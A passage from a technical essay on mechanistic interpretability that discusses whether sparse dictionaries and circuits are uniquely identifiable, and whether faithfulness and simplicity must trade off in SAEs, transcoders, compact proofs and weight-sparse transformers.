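If the activations do have this form, some theorems guarantee a single decomposition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data vector combines at most $k$ of $m$ fixed directions. If another dictionary of $m$ directions also rebuilds all the data exactly with at most $k$ active at a time, then under certain conditions it must contain the same directions, up to order and scale.

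The proof is short for $k = 1$. Each true direction appears on its own somewhere in the data, so the other dictionary must have a direction parallel to it. Two true directions can't be parallel to the same direction in the other dictionary, because they would then be parallel to each other. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

For larger $k$, the theorem requires that no vector have two different codes with at most $k$ active directions. Equivalently, every set of $2k$ directions must be linearly independent. The three directions 120 degrees apart, from the discussion of sparsity, meet this condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, since $A + B = -C$.

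The data must also be varied enough. It is sufficient that every possible set of $k$ directions appears in at least $k + 1$ data vectors with random strengths, which takes

$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

vectors. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had proved uniqueness from the same number of vectors in 2006, but they had also restricted what the rival dictionary and its codes could look like. Hillar and Sommer removed those restrictions.

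The guarantee is stronger if the true directions form a basis, with as many directions as neurons. Hillar and Sommer show that if an invertible matrix turns every vector with at most $k$ non-zero entries into another such vector, and $k$ is smaller than the dimension, the matrix can only reorder and rescale the entries. Requiring sparsity therefore rules out rotations that mix the directions. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, prove that if the strengths are random and sparse, a number of samples proportional to $n \log n$ is enough to determine a basis of $n$ dimensions with high probability. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, $n \log n$ is about 18,000.

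A unique dictionary may still be unreadable. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers randomly compressed patches of natural images to half their size and then learned a sparse dictionary. The directions looked random, but correlating their strengths with the uncompressed patches recovered the familiar edge-like patterns, which showed that the strengths were right. A researcher who judged the dictionary by its appearance would therefore have wrongly rejected it.

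### Do real activations meet the conditions?

None of the conditions is known to hold for the activations of a language model, and some of them probably fail.

| Condition | Language-model activations |
|---|---|
| The dictionary rebuilds the data exactly | Trained SAEs don't, and leave about 15% of the variance unexplained on Gemma-2-2B |
| At most $k$ of $m$ directions are active | Nobody knows $k$ or $m$, or whether the activations have this form at all |
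| Any $2k$ directions are independent | Possible in 2,304 dimensions for $k$ up to 1,152, but false if each day of the week has its own direction in one plane |
| Every combination of $k$ directions occurs | False for related concepts |

The last condition explains why absorption can happen. The "short" direction never appears without the "starts with S" direction, so a dictionary that replaces "short" with the sum of the two also rebuilds the data exactly. When one concept implies another, more than one sparse dictionary therefore rebuilds the data, and the misleading one is sparser.

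With 3,200 directions and 20 active at a time, there are also about $5 \times 10^{51}$ combinations, far more than any dataset could cover. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which much less data was enough and learning succeeded even with noisy measurements, though they had no proof for the noisy case.

### Synthetic activations with a known dictionary

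Even if only one dictionary fits, training may not find it. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, only TopK recovered more than a tenth of the known features. Feature frequencies ranged from about three inputs in a million to six in a hundred, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

In an easier version of the test, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, so none were rare. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Surprisingly, the other three types recovered almost none, with an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in that it limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions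 during training.

These failures don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which covers only exact reconstruction. The three SAEs left about a third of the variance unexplained, and with that much error, very different dictionaries can score similarly. The synthetic problem also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Hillar and Sommer cite a standard result that one can efficiently find the feature strengths for a *known* dictionary if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. With 20 of 3,200 features active, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 101, compared with 100 dimensions. For the sparsest Gemma SAEs in the same paper, it is about 546, compared with 2,304 dimensions. Real activations may therefore be easier in this respect, although correlated features make them harder in others.

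Korznikov and colleagues list the independence of their features as a limitation and report results on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three SAE types. All four types explained at least 77% of the variance. But the researchers think TopK's advantage is an artefact of synthetic data, because on real activations it did no better than the other types when compared with partly random SAEs.

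### Partly random SAEs on real activations

The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real activations scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on interpretability and causal editing. They scored slightly lower on probing, which tests how well a single latent detects a concept such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5). But these scores don't all come from the same partly random version. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

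| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No random version of the SAE matches the trained one on both probing and editing. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps are small enough, though, that a good score on one test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features.

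The version with decoder directions "close to random" is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any chosen perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Each latent therefore has a lot of room to tilt towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible tilt to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. They present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs, and they didn't test transcoders.

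### Different runs, different dictionaries

If there were only one good dictionary and training found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, which is another reason to be cautious about TopK's success on synthetic data.

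Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that runs disagree because training barely moves the directions. They saw one SAE reach an explained variance of 0.80, out of an eventual 0.86, in the first 5% of training, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random start. Another possible explanation is that the network has many more features than the SAE has latents, so each run finds a different subset of them. There would then be only one correct dictionary despite the disagreement, and merging several runs should give a more complete version of it.

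Changing the size of the dictionary causes a different kind of disagreement. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find *canonical units*, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Some latents in larger SAEs carried information that smaller SAEs lacked, so the smaller ones were incomplete. But many latents in larger SAEs were combinations of simpler ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Different subsets of a single list can't explain this, because it is unclear whether that list should include Einstein or the simpler concepts. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues did better. It used a similar number of pieces however many were available, though a stable number doesn't guarantee the same pieces.

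Requiring the parts to match human labels may not leave only one decomposition either. In their geometric analysis of SAEs, Zhang and colleagues treat each human concept and each latent as a set of inputs, and show that concepts and latents can match many to many. Three latents may each be active on every picture of a tiger, while one of them is also active on every picture of a car. A person could reasonably choose any of the three, or a combination, as the tiger part.

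### Many circuits for one small function

Circuits have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit and run each one as a separate network. They found 85 that always gave the right answer.

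They next looked for a logic gate that each neuron in a circuit could be computing. There were on average 536 consistent ways to do this per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Many of these contradict one another. For example, XOR can be computed in both of these ways:

$$(x \text{ or } y) \text{ and not } (x \text{ and } y), \qquad (x \text{ and not } y) \text{ or } (y \text{ and not } x).$$

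When both inputs are true, both intermediate steps are true in the first formula and false in the second. A network can't be using the same neurons for both formulas, but the data were consistent with either one.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't leave only one decomposition. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect and minimal matches, including some for each algorithm. Here "minimal" describes the match between neurons and variables, not the size of the circuit. Across many networks, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number from 38 to 910,000.

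The tiny task exaggerates the problem, since two true-or-false inputs allow only four cases, plus a little added noise. Consistent with this, training the network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations. Some of the 85 circuits may also be others with spare neurons attached, because the test checked only whether the output was right. But the problem doesn't seem confined to XOR, since the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

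Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out some of these explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the choice. They question why one extra neuron should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity left only one explanation.

### A network with two identical paths

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where no preference for simplicity could pick out a single circuit, however simplicity is defined. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. If we switch off one neuron, the output is still right. So $A$ alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, as is $B$ alone, and both are as small as possible. Swapping the names of the two neurons leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the neurons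 alike must score the two circuits equally.

More interventions do distinguish these circuits. If we force $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ still predicts 0. The circuit containing only $A$ fails in the same way when we force $B$ to 1, so only the circuit with both neurons passes. That circuit also has the best completeness score, because removing $A$ alone doesn't change the network's behaviour.

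But the circuit with both neurons is the whole network. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that are exactly right, and the whole network always stays in it. Interventions can therefore restore uniqueness by leaving only the trivial answer that the second requirement was meant to exclude.

### More constraints or several good answers

Some researchers respond by looking for stronger constraints. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation when too many fit the observations, and intervening in more ways when the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out.

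How well a second requirement narrows the choice depends on how the alternatives differ. The two XOR formulas describe different intermediate steps in the network, so researchers could in principle distinguish them by experiment, provided they don't allow arbitrary alignment maps. No experiment on the network can distinguish two invertible basis changes, so any further constraint must come from an assumption about what good parts are like, such as sparsity.

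The other response is to accept several good decompositions and choose by purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe a system with different quantities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. Given those choices, which explanations are best is a matter of fact, and researchers should report all of them if several tie. On this view, an SAE with separate latents for lowercase and capital "l" can be right for one task, and an SAE with one latent for both can be right for another.

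The second response seems better suited to SAEs, whose users mostly want to find, monitor or change particular concepts. If a latent reliably tracks a concept and passes intervention tests, it is useful however many other dictionaries exist. But accepting several dictionaries weakens claims about what a network lacks. A researcher who finds no latent for deception in one SAE can't conclude that the network doesn't represent deception, because an equally faithful and sparse SAE trained from another seed might have one.

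## Whether faithfulness and simplicity must trade off

Making a decomposition simpler usually makes it less accurate. For instance, an SAE trained with a heavier sparsity penalty has a lower L0 and a larger reconstruction error. If this tradeoff is unavoidable, no decomposition can be both simple and exact, and any requirement beyond faithfulness will reduce faithfulness. But the loss of accuracy could come from current methods, and a better method might avoid it.

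### The least complexity at each error

Given a family of decompositions, a measure of error, and a measure of complexity such as L0 or the number of bits, let $C(e)$ be the lowest complexity of any decomposition in the family whose error is at most $e$.

As $e$ grows, $C(e)$ can fall or stay level but can't rise, because a looser error limit keeps all the decompositions that met the stricter one and may add new ones. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) use this argument for SAEs in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, with L0 as the complexity and mean squared error as the error, and they need no assumptions about the data. A weak trade-off therefore holds by definition. We learn nothing about neural networks from it, since a flat curve would satisfy it too.

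At one end of the curve, the error may be as large as the variance, so the constant decomposition qualifies and the complexity is zero. At the other end, the error must be zero. The identity qualifies there, so $C(0)$ is at most the complexity of the identity. The main questions are how steeply the curve rises as the error shrinks, and whether $C(0)$ is far below the complexity of the identity.

### Exact features and dense remainders

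In the earlier sparsity example, three features point 120 degrees apart, and exactly one is active on each input, at strength 1. A dictionary of the three directions has zero error at an L0 of 1, while the two neurons need an average L0 of 5/3. Removing one direction from the dictionary lowers L0 to 2/3 and raises the average squared error to 1/3. Removing all three lowers L0 to 0 and raises the error to 1. Plotted against L0, the error falls in a straight line to zero at an L0 of 1, so activating more latents cannot reduce it further.

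Mencattini and colleagues derive the same line for any number of features, assuming that the features are perpendicular and always have strength 1 when active. If each latent matches one feature, then

$$\text{squared error} + L_0 = \text{average number of active features}.$$

Every active latent removes exactly one unit of error. If 20 features are active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 15 has an error of 5, and one with an L0 of 20 has none.

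Real activations may also contain a part that isn't sparse, such as noise or thousands of tiny contributions. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each activation vector is the sum of five perpendicular features of strength 1 and a Gaussian remainder with variance 0.01 in every direction. The table gives the average squared error when the decomposition keeps only the largest strengths.

| Active latents | Error without the remainder | Error with the remainder |
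|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0 | about 0.08 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first five latents each reduce the error by about one unit, and the sixth reduces it by less than a tenth of a unit. With the remainder included, no finite dictionary reaches zero error with fewer than 100 active latents, because sums of fewer than 100 of its directions cover only finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces, and a random vector almost never lies in one. Perfect faithfulness therefore takes 100 active latents, which is as many as the identity decomposition uses and 20 times as many as a decomposition that leaves 16% of the squared length unexplained.

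### The price of one meaning per latent

An SAE can get below the straight line by mixing features. An earlier example had two perpendicular features and an SAE that could use only one latent at a time. Tilting a latent between the features cut the error from 0.4 to 0.154 while L0 stayed at 0.8. On average, 1.2 features are active, so an SAE with one feature per latent would need an L0 of at least $1.2 - 0.154 \approx 1.05$ to match that error.

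Mencattini and colleagues therefore add polysemanticity as a third quantity next to error and L0. For $m$ latents with directions $d_i$ and true features with directions $v_\ell$, they define it as

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right).$$

A latent that lies along a true feature adds nothing to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular features adds 0.5. If we require a lower $P$ at the same error, fewer SAEs qualify, so the least possible L0 can only stay the same or rise. How much it rises depends on which features occur together. The increase can be zero for some data, but it can be large for a narrow SAE whose features often co-occur. In TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data with 20 features in six dimensions, tightening the limit on error, L0 or $P$ worsened the best achievable combinations of the other two.

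L0 may be a poor stand-in for interpretability, since the sparsest SAE at a given error may be one that mixes concepts. We can't measure $P$ on a real network, because we don't know the true features. Mencattini and colleagues argue that any valid substitute must show the same trade-off. They tested widely used measures on published SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2, and none clearly passed. Ratings by a language model, the most expensive measure, did worse than much simpler ones.

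### What the curves for real networks show

If real activations were exact combinations of $k$ features, the error of a good SAE should drop to zero once L0 reached $k$. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B left about 15% of the variance unexplained with 160 latents active. The activations may include a dense remainder, or more than 160 features may be active at a time.

A third possibility is that training failed to find the best dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues built their synthetic data so that a dictionary with zero error existed at the chosen L0, yet the trained SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained. An SAE's error at a given L0 can therefore be far above the lowest possible error, which makes it hard to infer the true curve of error against L0 from trained SAEs.

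In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) replaced MLPs in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-3B, with transcoders that could use only $K$ latents at a time, and measured the models' next-token loss for a range of values of $K$. The loss was highest at small $K$, the setting that researchers prefer for interpretability. One reason may be that a transcoder's output is a sum of $K$ directions, so for any one choice of latents it lies in a space of only $K$ dimensions, while the output of GPT-2's MLPs has 768.

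The shape of the curve also depends on how we measure error. Deshpande compares two measures in a simplified setting without sparsity, where the compression may keep only a limited number of directions. Dropping a direction with squared size $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error. But the loss in what a linear classifier could read from the activations is only

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + c}\right)^2,$$

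where $c$ is a constant from the classifier's training, and this levels off at 1 for large directions. With $c = 1$ and two directions of squared size 100 and 4, dropping the smaller one loses 4% of the squared length but about 40% of the readable information. A decomposition can therefore look nearly perfect on one curve and poor on the other.

Something similar happened with his SAEs for GPT-2. At the same error and sparsity (L0), the version that preserved more readable information did worse than the ordinary one on a task that requires working out who receives an object. One kind of faithfulness can therefore improve while another gets worse, even at the same sparsity.

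### GPT-2's neurons at the SAE's error

*Rate-distortion theory*, which goes back to Claude Shannon, addresses the same question for bits and allows any code. The *rate-distortion function* gives the lowest number of bits per item (the rate) that lets a receiver rebuild the data to within a given average error (the distortion). *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (2018) calls it the fundamental limit of data compression. Formally, the sender may encode a block of $P$ items together, and a rate $R$ is achievable if the sender can use $2^{PR}$ different messages and stay within the allowed error as $P$ grows without limit (*High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, 2023).

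For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution and variance $\sigma^2$, the standard result for a squared error of at most $D$ (up to $\sigma^2$) is

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}.$$

Reaching an error of a quarter of the variance takes one bit, and each further halving of the error takes another half bit. The number of bits grows without limit as the error approaches zero, which is the same problem as the dense remainder, expressed in bits.

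We can use this formula to adjust the comparison by Ayonrinde and colleagues of GPT-2's neurons (5,376 bits per token) with an SAE (1,405 bits) for the 7% of the variance that the SAE left unexplained. The arithmetic that follows is my own. If we allow the neurons the same 7% error, each entry needs at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.92$ bits, and all 768 entries need at most

$$768 \times 1.92 \approx 1{,}473 \text{ bits}.$$

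This limit holds for activations of any distribution, because a Gaussian is the hardest distribution to compress for a given variance. The neurons' code is now within 5% of the SAE's length, so nearly all of the SAE's fourfold advantage came from encoding the neurons more precisely.

The 1,473-bit figure is a theoretical limit for long blocks. Rounding each entry separately and then coding the results efficiently takes roughly a quarter of a bit more per entry, or about 1,670 bits in total. The SAE's figure is also an upper bound.

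Other considerations favour the neurons. The SAE's decoder takes about 134 million bits, while the receiver of the neurons' code needs little more than a mean and a variance for each entry. The limit is also lower when some directions have more variance than others. Suppose that 100 of the 768 directions have 80% of the variance and the rest share the other 20% equally. A sender who uses more bits for the high-variance directions then needs only about 896 bits for the same error, compared with the SAE's 1,405.

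A short code is therefore not necessarily a readable one. Rounding every neuron to about two bits gives a short description, but each neuron keeps all its meanings and GPT-2 is no easier to understand. This weakens the case for description length as the second requirement, because the comparison with GPT-2's neurons was the main evidence from a language model that code length rules out the identity decomposition.

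### Changing the permitted parts

The tradeoff curve depends on which family of decompositions we allow. If we add decompositions to the family and keep the same measures of error and complexity, the lowest complexity at each error can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise.

Gauderis and colleagues give a small example in which complexity falls while the error stays at zero. A linear classifier turns 64 numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. They measure complexity by counting 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram of the computation.

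| Decomposition | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| A hidden layer that feeds both outputs | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| The same hidden layer, feeding only the animal output | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |
| One matrix for each output | 128 | 7 | 1,136 |

All four compute the same function. The last row is my addition. In the third row, the hidden layer and the matrix after it are both linear and feed only the animal scores, so they can be multiplied into a single smaller matrix. Any calculated length is therefore only an upper bound on the shortest possible length. Gauderis and colleagues prove such a bound, showing that the shortest explanation is never longer than the description of the parts plus the description of how they relate to human concepts.

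However, a larger family may give up some of another kind of faithfulness. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a transcoder has to match one MLP at a time, so it can't merge a computation that runs across several layers. Methods that only have to match the whole network's output can merge it, but parts of their explanations may not correspond to anything in the original network.

Oldfield and colleagues claim to escape the trade-off by changing the parts. In their *Mixture of Decoders* (MxD), each part is a whole linear map instead of a single direction. If $h$ is the list of hidden activations in the MLP, the layer's output is

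$$\sum_{n} a_n W_n^\top h, \qquad W_n = W\,\text{diag}(c_n),$$

where only $K$ of the strengths $a_n$ are non-zero. All the maps share one matrix $W$, and map $n$ rescales its output with its own list of multipliers $c_n$. For GPT-2 this gives 21,490 maps in a layer with 37.7 million parameters, the same as a transcoder with 24,576 latents. Storing the maps as separate matrices would take about 51 billion numbers. If none of the multipliers is zero, each $W_n$ has the same rank as $W$, so the output isn't confined to $K$ dimensions.

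In a comparison of 108 trained layers, including transcoders and related baselines, MxDs preserved the language model's loss about equally well at every value of $K$ tested. At the smallest values of $K$, their reconstruction error was up to ten times lower than that of transcoders. At $K = 32$, they were also competitive with transcoders at detecting concepts such as news topics and at steering generated text.

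But the count of active parts leaves out $h$, which is dense. In GPT-2, $h$ has 3,072 activations per MLP, which take about 21,500 bits at 7 bits each, while the 32 active maps take about 685 bits. MxDs can also represent the identity decomposition. If $W$ is the MLP's own output matrix and one map is always on with strength 1 and all its multipliers equal to 1, the MxD copies the original MLP exactly with $K = 1$. In practice, the trained MxDs did learn one shared map that performs a common base transformation, though they can also be trained without it, with slightly lower accuracy.

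MxDs are useful for replacing an MLP with specialised parts without much loss. They don't disprove the trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity, because most of the complexity has moved into activations that are not counted.

### Proofs of a network's accuracy

Complexity can also be the amount of computation needed to prove something about a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, turns an explanation of a network into a program that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound is faithful if it is close to the true accuracy, and the proof is simple if the program needs little computation. The counterpart of the identity decomposition is a program that runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

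Gross and colleagues tried several kinds of proof that guarantee a minimum accuracy on 151 small transformers. They estimated each proof's length from its number of arithmetic operations and its tightness from the ratio of guaranteed to true accuracy. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds. They also measured how much each proof relied on understanding the network by counting the free numbers its explanation left to be read off the weights. Proofs that relied less on understanding tended to be longer, though Gross and colleagues call this correlation only suggestive.

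Tightness and shortness trade off among the proofs available at any one time, but a better explanation can make a proof both shorter and tighter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as good if it improves the best available combinations of tightness and length. They list later work on the same method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The main limitation for interpretability in general is that the proofs concern a network's accuracy on a task, while a decomposition is usually supposed to reproduce the network's internal activations too.

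### Networks trained to be simple

Researchers can also change the network instead of the explanation. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At equal next-token loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

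The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects that it is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head ten layers later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. The model uses that value to predict the closing mark.

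Researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict when a model would fail. The model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging the signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected it to fail when more text diluted the average. It did fail on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the explanation is faithful than the circuit's size is, though other researchers have argued that the method for finding these circuits can misrepresent the models.

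In such a network, the original neurons and weights are the simple parts, so the decomposition is exact by definition. Faithfulness and simplicity therefore don't conflict, but simplicity can limit what the network can do. With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero gave smaller circuits but a worse next-token loss. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both.

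The improvement does increase the description length somewhat. The number of bits needed to specify the location of each non-zero weight grows with the logarithm of the total number of weights, just as specifying a latent takes more bits in a larger dictionary. With 10 million non-zero weights, a network ten times larger needs about 33 million more bits. This increase is worth accepting if the circuits get much simpler.

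*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in dense models. The zeros need no explanation, so counting them raises the share of interpretable weights further. But the original team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a problem, along with the extra computation needed for training.

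A simple network also doesn't explain an existing one. To address this, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, small maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model at every layer. The sparse model has to match the dense model's computation, so the bridges can reintroduce reconstruction error. The results are preliminary.

### A method, a vocabulary or every explanation

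The claim that faithfulness and simplicity must trade off could be about a particular method, a particular vocabulary of parts, or every possible explanation.

There is good evidence that faithfulness and simplicity trade off within a given method. Transcoders and compact proofs both show this. Alignment maps show a similar pattern: more flexible maps matched an algorithm better than simple ones, but researchers learned less from them. A better method can always change this kind of trade-off, however.

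For a given vocabulary, such as linear dictionaries of a fixed size, only the weak version is certain. Showing that the curve is steep for real activations would require proving that no dictionary of that size, however it was trained, can get below a certain error at a certain L0. Training more SAEs can't show this, because each one gives only an upper bound on the lowest achievable error. For narrow behaviours, a few components can be enough for high faithfulness. About 200 MLP neurons, for example, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

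If complexity is measured in bits, there is little support for the claim that faithfulness and simplicity must trade off for every possible explanation. Sending GPT-2's weights once and then the text, at 15.6 bits per token, lets the receiver compute every activation exactly. Tolerating errors could save at most those 15.6 bits, about 1% of the SAE's 1,405. Some trade-off remains, because rounding the weights more coarsely would save some of their 2 billion bits but introduce small errors. Still, the exact description is already short, and its only fault is that people can't read it.

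If complexity instead means difficulty for a human reader, nobody has proved whether faithfulness and simplicity must trade off. Gauderis and colleagues draw on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable network. Even if the conjecture is true, the rest of the behaviour could be very hard to explain, so complexity could still rise steeply as the error approaches zero.
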